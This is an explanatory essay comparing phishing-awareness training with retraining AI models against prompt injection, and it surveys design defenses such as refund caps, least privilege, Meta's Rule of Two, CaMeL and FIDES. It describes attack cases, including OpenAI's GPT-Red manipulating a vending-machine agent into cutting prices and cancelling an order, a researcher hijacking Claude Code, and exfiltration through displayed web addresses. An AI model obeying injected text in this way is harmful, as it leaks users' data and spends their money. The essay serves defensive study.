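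People also forget their training. In earlier studies, scores on security quizzes rose right after training but fell back to the old level within four or five months, or within one month in a study by Zhang. But forgetting cannot be the main reason the annual course did so little, because employees who had finished it in the past few weeks clicked no less than the rest. People taking a quiz know to look for deception, whereas a real phishing email arrives among dozens of messages that need an answer.

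Finally, a good lure can deceive people who know about phishing. When the simulated email was about a problem with the employee's login account, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1.1% of the trained groups. When it was about a change to the vacation policy, 31.0% of the control group clicked, compared with between 29.9% and 32.0% of the trained groups. Account warnings are a textbook example of phishing, whereas employers do announce changes to vacation policy, and staff have good reason to read about them. The pattern has exceptions. Training cut clicks by about three percentage points on a dress code notice that deceived 30% of the control group.

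### How safety investigators rank fixes

Patient-safety specialists ranked training near the bottom of their list of remedies well before these trials. They usually use the Action Hierarchy, which sorts fixes by how much each relies on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed it in 2001 from a similar ranking used to protect workers in other industries, and it appears in the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide for hospitals, *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015).

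| Strength | Kinds of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Physical changes, forcing functions, simpler or standardized processes, visible involvement by leaders | Tubing that connects only to the correct device |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, more staff, fewer distractions, separating look-alikes, simulation-based training with refreshers | Storing similar drugs apart |
| Weaker | Ordinary training, warnings, new policies, double checks | A memo telling staff to check drips every two hours |

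A forcing function is a design that makes the wrong action impossible or very difficult. One example is the interlock that would have stopped bomber crews from retracting the wheels on the runway. In the wrong-bottle case, the manager's refresher course and reminder email are weak actions, and moving the bottles apart is an intermediate one.

The National Patient Safety Foundation accepts that staff often need training to do their jobs well, but it objects to relying on training alone, partly because trained staff eventually leave. It therefore tells investigators to recommend at least one stronger or intermediate action after every review.

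The ranking rests more on engineering experience than on trials. The foundation appeals to principles that safety engineers have used for over fifty years and cites a few hospital studies. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023), a review of hospital investigations, says such hierarchies have "minimal empirical evidence" behind them in healthcare. None of the 11 studies reviewed fully reported whether incidents recurred, so the studies cannot show whether hospitals that chose stronger fixes had fewer accidents.

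The evidence is better for the top of the ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 systematic review, covers 17 studies of engineering controls, which are changes to equipment or surroundings that remove a hazard or keep people away from it. Their effects ranged from modest to strong. The effects were especially large when the control worked regardless of what people did, notably with changes that prevent needlestick injuries in hospitals, and smaller when workers still had to make decisions.

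The order of the hierarchy's lower tiers is less certain, and the phishing trials do not fit it well. Lain and colleagues also tested a short warning above the simulated emails. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group with the short warning clicked 1,427 times, 64% fewer. Embedded phishing exercises achieved far less. Yet the hierarchy puts warnings in the same tier as ordinary training, one tier below simulation-based training, which the exercises resemble. The warnings did have an unrealistic advantage, because they appeared only on the simulated phishing emails. A real filter would also flag harmless messages, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

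Ho and colleagues recommend spending limited money on technical measures instead, such as a hardware device that employees need in addition to their password, or a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine site. Both can protect an employee who has believed a phishing email. The trial tested neither measure, and they stop only certain kinds of phishing.

### How often investigators still recommend training

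Hospital investigators recommend training more than anything else. Lea and colleagues extracted 4,579 recommendations from published studies of hospital investigations, and 27% of them were for training or education. Of the recommendations that fit into the hierarchy, fewer than 7% were strong.

More recent investigations are much the same. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states from 2022 and 2023. They rated 6% of the recommendations as strong and 43% as weak, and 16% of all the recommendations were for training and education. The incident investigators claimed to take a systems approach in almost every report, but in 32 reports they attributed the incident only to the people involved.

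The cause an investigator names strongly influences the remedy. *Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, found that when investigators named staff behavior as a root cause, they generally recommended discussing the incident at meetings, re-educating the person involved or holding a one-off training session, and did not address the reasons for the behavior.

Investigators also have practical reasons to prefer training. Lea and colleagues suggest that internal investigators may concentrate on what they think they can change. According to Bowditch and colleagues, investigators may doubt that anyone will carry out their recommendations, and managers with tight budgets can struggle to approve them. A hospital can arrange a course within weeks, whereas new equipment competes with everything else in the budget. Grant Ho told the University of Chicago that insurers and regulators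 often require annual security training, so many companies have to keep providing it even if they doubt it works.

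## Whether retraining a model is the same kind of fix

A company that has its manipulated agent's model retrained seems to be choosing the remedy that helped phishing victims so little. Someone who had just read the phishing trials might argue:

1. Awareness training tries to change the person who fell for the deception and leaves everything around that person as it was.
2. Retraining does the same with a model.
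3. Fixes of this kind are weak.
4. So retraining is a weak fix.

The first premise is true of most courses. An employee at UC San Diego Health who finished the lesson still had the same password and the same inbox, and strangers could still write to it.

The second premise is right about the model's surroundings, since a payroll assistant with a retrained model could still open the salary file and send it to any address. Retraining also differs from fitting Chapanis's wheel-shaped knob to a lever in a bomber. The knob helped copilots who were just as tired and hurried as before, whereas retraining is meant to improve the model, which is in the copilot's position. That difference remains even if, as a developer might object, the model is part of the system and changing its weights is an engineering change.

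The third premise combines two claims. A fix can be weak because it hardly changes what people do, as in the San Diego trial, where training cut clicks by 1.7 percentage points. It can also be weak because a wrong choice still causes harm, however rare wrong choices become. The first weakness may not apply to models, because many of its causes, such as people closing the training page after a few seconds, are specific to people. The only way to find out how much retraining changes a model's behavior is to measure it.

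### How OpenAI retrains against injected content

One method is adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacks designed to defeat it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains the company's version, which it named after the attacking model at its center. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to find injections that work. The accompanying paper, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), calls the algorithm self-play, because attacker and defenders improve by competing with each other. The process runs roughly like this:

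1. Engineers build simulated tasks in which the attacker controls one thing that an agent will read, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. They also define what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes how a defending model responds, and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection works. The defender earns one for resisting the injection and completing the user's task. Training adjusts the weights of both to make the rewarded behavior more likely.
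4. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones, and the cycle repeats.
5. Once GPT-Red has finished training, OpenAI uses it to generate attacks for training the model that it will release.

The defender's reward depends on completing the task because a model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless. OpenAI reports that the retrained model kept all its normal capabilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests. This result matters because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example suggests that an agent can become safer simply by ignoring more genuine requests. Retraining still doesn't solve the problem they raise, because it can't give an agent the means to check an approval.

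OpenAI first tested the automated attacker, GPT-Red, in rebuilt environments from the Gray Swan competition, which were not among GPT-Red's training scenarios. GPT-Red and human attackers tried to manipulate an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A model that resists human testers may therefore still be easy for a good automated attacker to manipulate.

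The company then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a new family of direct attacks that worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but work less than 10% of the time on Sol.

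These figures concern direct injection. The payroll email was an indirect injection, an attack hidden in content that an agent processes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against Sol, about 75 times the direct rate.

The 0.05% also partly reflects Sol's familiarity with the attacker. OpenAI tested it on scenarios it had kept out of training, but the attacks came from the same attacker that had produced Sol's training examples. Someone with different habits might succeed more often. This kind of test can't easily rule out Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models memorize familiar attacks, so results from outside attackers are more informative.

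### Written guidance

A company that only runs an agent usually can't retrain the model, but it can add advice to the model's instructions. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) tests this approach with SCAM (Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure), a benchmark of 30 office situations with simulated email, a web browser and a password vault. Eight models went through every situation three times without help and three times with 1,200 words of general security guidance. Across all the runs, critical failures, such as leaking a password or paying a fraudulent shop, fell from 287 without the guidance to 10 with it.

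In one scenario, the user asked the agent to forward meeting notes that contained passwords to a colleague. Every model forwarded them on every run without the guidance, but six of the eight caught the passwords every time with it. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 typed the user's password into a fake login page and only afterward pointed out that the address was false. It evidently had the knowledge to spot the fake but applied it too late, like employees who do well on a security quiz and then click a phishing link. With the guidance, it gave the warning earlier, while summarizing the inbox.

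The guidance leaves the model's weights unchanged, so this isn't retraining, and the model goes back to its old behavior when it no longer receives the guidance. Most of the scenarios also don't involve prompt injection. The agent faithfully follows an ordinary request from its user, and doing so leads to a dangerous outcome. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much written advice would protect the payroll assistant.

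1Password also sells a password manager that it hopes agents will use, and it wrote both the guidance and the test. The guidance doesn't mention any of the scenarios, but Meller credits particular rules with particular gains. For example, a rule about reading content before sharing it solved the problem of the meeting notes. Scenarios written by someone else would show whether the guidance also helps with dangers its writers did not have in mind. Meller gives no figures on how often the guided models refused harmless requests.

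OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar effect from a policy that tells agents when to stop and ask for the user's approval. In tests on office tasks full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, adding the policy to the instructions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but cut the newer GPT-6 Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. SCAM shows the same pattern, with the weakest model's safety score rising from 35% to 95% and the best model's from 92% to 98%. Guidance seems to help a model more when its training has done less to make it safe.

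The guidance works more like a checklist than like security training for people, which is Meller's comparison. An agent has the guidance in its context every time it opens an email, while an employee may get a phishing email months after the training. Patient-safety specialists rank checklists above ordinary training, so Meller's comparison undersells the guidance.

### Current attack success rates

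Developers publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which means 2.87% succeeded.

Anthropic released its small, cheap model Claude Haiku 5.5 in the same week. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, gives no rates but reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models in tests against adaptive attackers, who change the attack after seeing how the defense responds. It did worse than Anthropic's larger models on a benchmark from Gray Swan, mostly in tasks where it operated a computer through the screen.

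Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test in the card. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested, according to the launch page quoted in Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026).

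Opus 5.5 is worse than earlier models at resisting malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. When the payroll manager pastes an email into the chat, the email is labeled as her own words rather than as a tool's output, so the model has to work out from the wording which part is her request. Digital Matters could not find out how large the decline was. Developers can evidently make a model more resistant through one channel and less resistant through another in the same release, much as SecAlign's extra training made it more willing to act on false claims of authorization.

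More figures are available for slightly older models, which the table lists from newest to oldest. The Claude figures are for models that reasoned before acting and had no additional safeguards.

| Model | Indirect injections that succeeded in the developer's own tests | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% in coding, 0.54% in computer use, 3.70% in browsing | 2.0% |
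| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% or 20.0%, depending on the set of attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% in coding, 7.14% in computer use, 31.5% in browsing | 5.5% |

Both companies improved a great deal from one model to the next. The rates in the middle column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. Even the Gray Swan column mixes two versions of the benchmark. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition and tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic used 1,130 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about a third higher on OpenAI's set (27.0%) than on Anthropic's (20.0%). The difference between Astra and Opus 5 is much larger, with Astra's 8.5% more than four times Opus 5's 2.0%, so Opus 5 is probably more resistant to attacks like these.

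Luna was the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's own tests and the least resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark. A company that relies on a single test to choose between them could easily choose wrongly.

### From one attempt to a million

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show how to read such rates. In the model's July 2026 card, Anthropic reports that a single attack from the Gray Swan set had a 0.2% chance of success, and that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt were independent and had the same 0.2% chance, the chance within 15 attempts would be:

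1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ = 1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

The reported figure is a third lower. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

The likely explanation is that some situations are much riskier than others. If attacks never worked in 27 of the benchmark's 28 scenarios and worked 5.6% of the time in the other, the average chance for a single attempt would still be 0.2% (5.6% ÷ 28). With 15 attempts, the attacker would have a 58% chance in the weak scenario and none in the rest, for an average of 2.1%. Extra attempts wouldn't help in the 27 safe scenarios, and in the weak one many of them would come after the attacker had succeeded. Other distributions would fit Anthropic's two figures about as well, so this is only an illustration.

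In Anthropic's test of computer use, an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

The same pattern appeared on an older Gray Swan benchmark. A single attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, as the technology news site The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have produced at least one success in 99% of cases, but the actual figure was 63%.

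A company that runs an agent therefore needs to know whether its own product resembles one of the weak scenarios, which the average attack success rate doesn't show. In the coding tests against Opus 5, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, even though only 0.56% of all attempts succeeded.

Suppose a popular office assistant reads a million emails with injected content. If each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 2,000. At the 0.5% rate of the previous model, Opus 4.8, it would have been 5,000. These expected numbers are the same whether or not the attempts are independent.

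The actual number could be far lower than 2,000 for everyday mail, however, because Gray Swan's attacks had already worked on several models, while much of the injected text that Google found on the web was crude or harmless. It could also be far higher. If the million emails are all copies of one message, 56,000 will succeed when that message exploits a weakness that lets it through 5.6% of the time, and none will when it exploits no weakness.

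### Attackers who adapt

The Gray Swan rates come from a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on such a set and still be vulnerable to new approaches. In *The attacker moves second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers to defeat 12 published defenses, most of them at success rates above 90%. Heaton (2026) describes another case in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had scored 0.00% in a test that Anthropic commissioned, but in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger made a small number of attempts against it and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of them.

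The commissioned test was not especially small, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. If those 720 runs had been independent samples of everything an attacker might try, a result of zero would mean that the true rate was very probably below about 0.4%. But nobody can randomly sample attacks that don't exist yet. The result applied only to the 72 scenarios tested, and Rehberger tried something outside them.

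Anthropic told Rehberger that Claude Code was behaving as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. If the company is right, the agent did not depart from what its developer intended. The result would then be a criticism of the design, and retraining the model to follow that design more faithfully would not help.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran with Anthropic's auto mode, which screens what the model reads and blocks actions that look dangerous. Without auto mode or other safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129. Retraining had made the model much harder to manipulate than Opus 4.8, against which attackers succeeded in 81 scenarios, but the remaining protection came from software around the model.

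Nasr and colleagues attacked defenses from 2025 or earlier, and adaptive attackers do far worse against the models of 2026, so their results aren't a forecast for current models either. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attacker's success rate fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5. That attacker had practiced on earlier models, so one that practiced on Opus 5 might do better. But Anthropic points out that its tests favor the attacker, who knows the scenarios and gets many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

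Some evidence from outside the laboratories is also encouraging. In a public challenge that Willison (2026) describes, people sent about 6,000 emails to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. If the emails are treated as independent attempts, the success rate is very probably below 0.05%. Willison considers this consistent with his impression that the laboratories' training is making injections much harder. However, the agent also had written rules against acting on emails, so the challenge can't separate the effect of training from that of guidance. As far as anyone knows, the attackers were also mostly people, and GPT-Red easily outperformed human attackers.

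### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

Several of the reasons awareness training does so little don't apply to retraining a model. Embedded training reached only the employees who clicked, whereas retraining changes every agent that runs the new version, though a company that stays on an old version gets no benefit. Employees could close the lesson without reading it, and often did, but a model's training runs through all the examples the developer supplies. The effect also doesn't fade over the following months, because the model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Later training can still undo an earlier gain, which may be what happened with pasted text in Opus 5.5.

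Developers can also find out whether retraining worked before anyone relies on the model. The San Diego researchers needed a long trial with an untrained control group to detect a small average effect. A developer can run the old and new models through the same scenarios thousands of times and withhold the new one if it does worse. The comparison covers only the attacks in the test, but for those attacks it is much better evidence than employers usually have about whether a training course worked.

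Models also have a disadvantage compared with people, because agents at different companies that run the same model share its weaknesses. Anthropic notes that one piece of injected content on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim. Every copy of a model benefits from retraining, but any weakness the retraining misses also remains in every copy.

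Anyone with access to the model behind an agent can also test attacks in private and use only the one that works. A fraudster targeting a payroll manager has no copy of her to practice on, and a failed attempt may put her on guard. OpenAI demonstrated this kind of practice with GPT-Red and an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practiced on a simulation that closely resembled it. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

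Outsiders would have found this harder, because they would have had to build the simulation themselves and OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red. When OpenAI instructed an ordinary GPT-5.5 to attack a coding agent, it stole data in fewer of ten test scenarios than GPT-Red did. But rehearsing attacks in a simulation weakens Anthropic's point about detection, because the victim can't see the failed attempts.

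In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a December 2025 post about its browser agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering aimed at people and acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved. The Decoder objected to the comparison with scams.

There are good reasons to object to comparing manipulated models with gullible people. A person may believe a stranger's email but will rarely mistake it for an order from the boss. A model can make that mistake, because only its training leads it to treat the two differently. An injection can therefore work without being persuasive, if the model mistakes it for something the user said. Ye and colleagues found evidence of such confusion in the models they studied. The comparison with human gullibility can make this weakness in the technology seem unavoidable, with nobody in particular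 responsible for it.

The comparison is fairer for attacks like the restructuring email that OpenAI published, which might have fooled a careful employee too. As developers train models to ignore blunt commands, attackers have more reason to write messages like this. The agent then faces a problem closer to the manager's, since both have to judge whether a plausible request is genuine.

The analogy understates how much retraining can change behavior. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of injections in Anthropic's coding tests fell by 92%, far more than any change in the San Diego trial. But the analogy is right that retraining leaves the agent's surroundings unchanged. The expected loss from injections is roughly the number that an agent reads, multiplied by the share that succeed and by the damage from each success. Retraining reduces only the share that succeed, and an attacker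 who finds a weak spot can raise that share again. At a success rate of 0.2%, about one payroll email in 500 would still get through and expose the same salary file as before.

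## Design changes that limit what a deceived agent can do

Design changes can reduce the harm from a successful attack, even if attacks succeed as often as before. For example, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose refunds are capped, which limits the loss when a customer deceives the worker. OpenAI advises companies to ask which controls should apply to a human in the agent's position, and to apply the same ones to the agent.

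An agent may need tighter controls than a person, though, because a trick that works once can work many times before anyone notices. A worker talks to one customer at a time and may grow suspicious after hearing the same story three times in an afternoon. An agent can hold thousands of conversations at once, usually without seeing in one what was said in the others.

### What a refund cap saves

Suppose an online shop's agent receives 10,000 hostile messages a year, 0.2% of them succeed, and the shop loses $5,000 each time. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The expected loss is:

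10,000 × 0.002 × $5,000 = $100,000

If retraining halves the success rate, the shop loses $50,000. If the shop instead has its payment software reject any refund above $100, the same 20 messages succeed but cost only $2,000 in total. To match that by retraining alone, the developer would have to cut the success rate to 0.004%, a fiftieth of the original rate.

Suppose an adaptive attacker finds a story that the agent believes half the time, and all 10,000 messages use it. The shop loses $25 million without the cap and $500,000 with it. The loss has grown 250-fold in both cases, so the cap reduces the loss from each successful attack but doesn't protect the shop from a rising success rate. A limit on the yearly total does protect it. If the agent can refund at most $20,000 a year without a person's approval, the shop can't lose more than that this way, however good the attacker is. An attacker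 could use up the whole amount in January and leave honest customers waiting for a person, so the shop would do better to spread the limit over the year and send an alert when refunds exceed the planned pace.

Retraining is still worthwhile alongside the cap. If the shop had only the $100 cap, halving the success rate would save another $250,000 in the bad year.

The example assumes that nobody can get around the cap and that the number of messages stays the same. An attacker who wants $5,000 now needs 50 successful claims instead of one, and might automate them. The example also omits the cost of the cap. If 1,000 honest customers a year have claims above the cap, and an employee spends $5 worth of time on each, the shop pays $5,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $98,000. If only 0.01% of hostile messages could deceive the model, the expected loss without a cap would be $5,000. The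 cap would then cost about as much as it saved in an ordinary year, and would serve as insurance against a better attacker.

Software can cap the amount of a refund, but it can't limit the harm from a leaked salary file in the same way, because most of the harm is done once a single copy leaves the company. To protect information, the designer has to block the channels through which it could leave.

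### Sources and sinks

OpenAI looks for such routes with source-and-sink analysis, an established method in security engineering. A source is anything through which an attacker can influence the agent, such as an inbox or a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so the designer lists the sources and sinks, works out which sources can affect which sinks, and removes or guards those connections. In the payroll case, the source is the inbox and the sink is the tool that sends mail. EchoLeak's sink was less obvious: the program that displayed Copilot's answers and contacted any web address in them.

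Many companies screen the text an agent receives with an "AI firewall", which classifies it as ordinary or malicious. OpenAI reports that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

OpenAI's Safe Url check detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, for example by opening a web address that contains it. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way to continue. The check also covers pages that OpenAI's Atlas browser opens. Writing a more persuasive email doesn't help an attacker get past the check, because it examines only the outgoing data.

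### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the permissions that its current task requires. Summarizing an inbox requires reading mail, but not searching a shared drive or sending anything. In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc sketches an email agent that can read the inbox and create drafts but can't send them, open file storage or change forwarding rules. Its access expires after 15 minutes. An attacker who completely controlled this agent could make it write strange drafts, which the user would see before sending.

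An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, even if it has been deceived. But somebody has to work out which tools each task requires. That is easy for a product with one job and harder for a general assistant, whose job changes with every request.

One solution is to have the model choose its tools from the user's request before it reads anything else, and to switch off the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with injections planted in the data. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The remaining 20 presumably succeeded because the attacker needed a tool that the task also needed, such as email when the assistant has to answer a client.

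### Two properties out of three

Willison calls the combination he found in EchoLeak (private data, malicious text and a way to send data out) the "lethal trifecta". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
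- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's rule covers more than Willison's trifecta because it includes changes an agent can make without leaking data, such as deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision by a person or through another reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant. If the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, the attacker's text never reaches the model. If it has no access to real data, it has nothing to leak. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft, it can't deliver the data to the attacker. Restricting the recipients would suit the payroll manager best, since she needs to read outsiders' mail and work with real files. An agent can also change its properties during a session, for example by researching a question on the web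 and then permanently losing the ability to communicate before it opens any internal files.

The rule works only if the designer recognizes every way the agent can send data out. Someone reviewing Copilot could easily have wrongly decided that it couldn't communicate externally, because it had no tool for sending mail. Meta acknowledges that the rule also doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answer. Barracuda found attackers trying to plant a false change to a supplier's payment details in summaries, and the rule wouldn't stop that change from reaching the employee.

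### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases its designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. With this design, a shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. This prevents text in the results from manipulating the chatbot, but it also limits the chatbot to the actions its designers put on the list.

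A more flexible agent commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email her boss today's schedule, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or a recipient, but it can change what the email says.

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model can pass on what the quarantined model wrote without seeing it. For a search through many files, the designer can give each file its own quarantined model and restrict that model's output to a simple answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can then cause its own misclassification but can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

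CaMeL, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) attributes to Google DeepMind, develops the two-model design further by having the privileged model write a computer program. With the payroll manager's request, it would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model receives her request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarize them and displays the summary.
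2. Ordinary software runs the program. The quarantined model reads all thirty emails, including the stranger's, and returns some text.
3. The software records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before every use of a tool, it checks these records against the company's policies.

The program has no step that searches the drive or sends mail, and nothing in the stranger's email can add one. The stranger could still corrupt the summary. If the manager had also asked the assistant to answer her mail, the program would include a sending step, and the policies would matter much more. One policy could forbid sending payroll data to anyone who doesn't already have permission to read it.

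### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that lets the model keep planning as it goes. It uses an approach called information-flow control. Every piece of data has a label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes on the restrictions of every source. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a text that draws on both.

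FIDES then enforces policies on the agent's actions. For example, the agent can take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, and it can send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

FIDES hides untrusted text, such as a stranger's email, behind a placeholder, because everything the planning model did after reading it directly would count as untrusted. When the planning model needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, a quarantined model reads the email and answers yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but cannot use it to pass an instruction to the planning model.

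### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The percentages below are the shares of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
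| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, but average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 42% with an ordinary agent and to 50% with FIDES. Some of the loss occurred because the model sometimes confused the placeholders. With the stronger reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

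The results showing zero successful attacks depend on correctly labeling which data is untrusted. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real company has no list of the types attackers will use. They also excluded a few cases that the benchmark had counted as successful attacks, including some in which the agent did what the attacker wanted and the policies permitted it.

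In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and tested five models with and without CaMeL. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. All the attacks that still succeeded worked because one agent had put an outsider's text into its instructions to another agent, which then treated the text as trusted. When the researchers made the agents pass such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

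The averages combine very different results for different models. CaMeL cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attack had worked on GPT-5.5 even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers might do better against GPT-5.5 than this benchmark's attacks did.

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw a result showing that it needed another step.

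CaMeL was less useful in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which reports results on newly generated test cases. It cut the attack success rate from 17.5% without a defense to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean incoming text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 cases. If so, only two more attacks succeeded with PromptArmor than with CaMeL.

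Text filters tend to do well in tests with fixed attacks but weaken when an attacker adapts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise attacks against ten defenses, based only on which attempts had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter, had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised ones succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, though it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

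Two other designs in the same study reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Progent limits the agent's permissions to what the request requires, and ROPE checks whether sensitive details, such as a payee, trace back to the user. Some of the study's researchers also designed ROPE, but the results still suggest that a company can get much of the protection with a much smaller loss of completed tasks than under CaMeL.

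Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, try to reduce the loss by having a temporary branch of the agent read the untrusted text and return a short answer in a fixed format. The main agent then continues with its labels unchanged. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code and change files without reaching the rest of the computer. If an attacker gets the agent to run a destructive command, the damage stays inside the sandbox. Designers often add a network limit, which blocks every outside address except those on an approved list.

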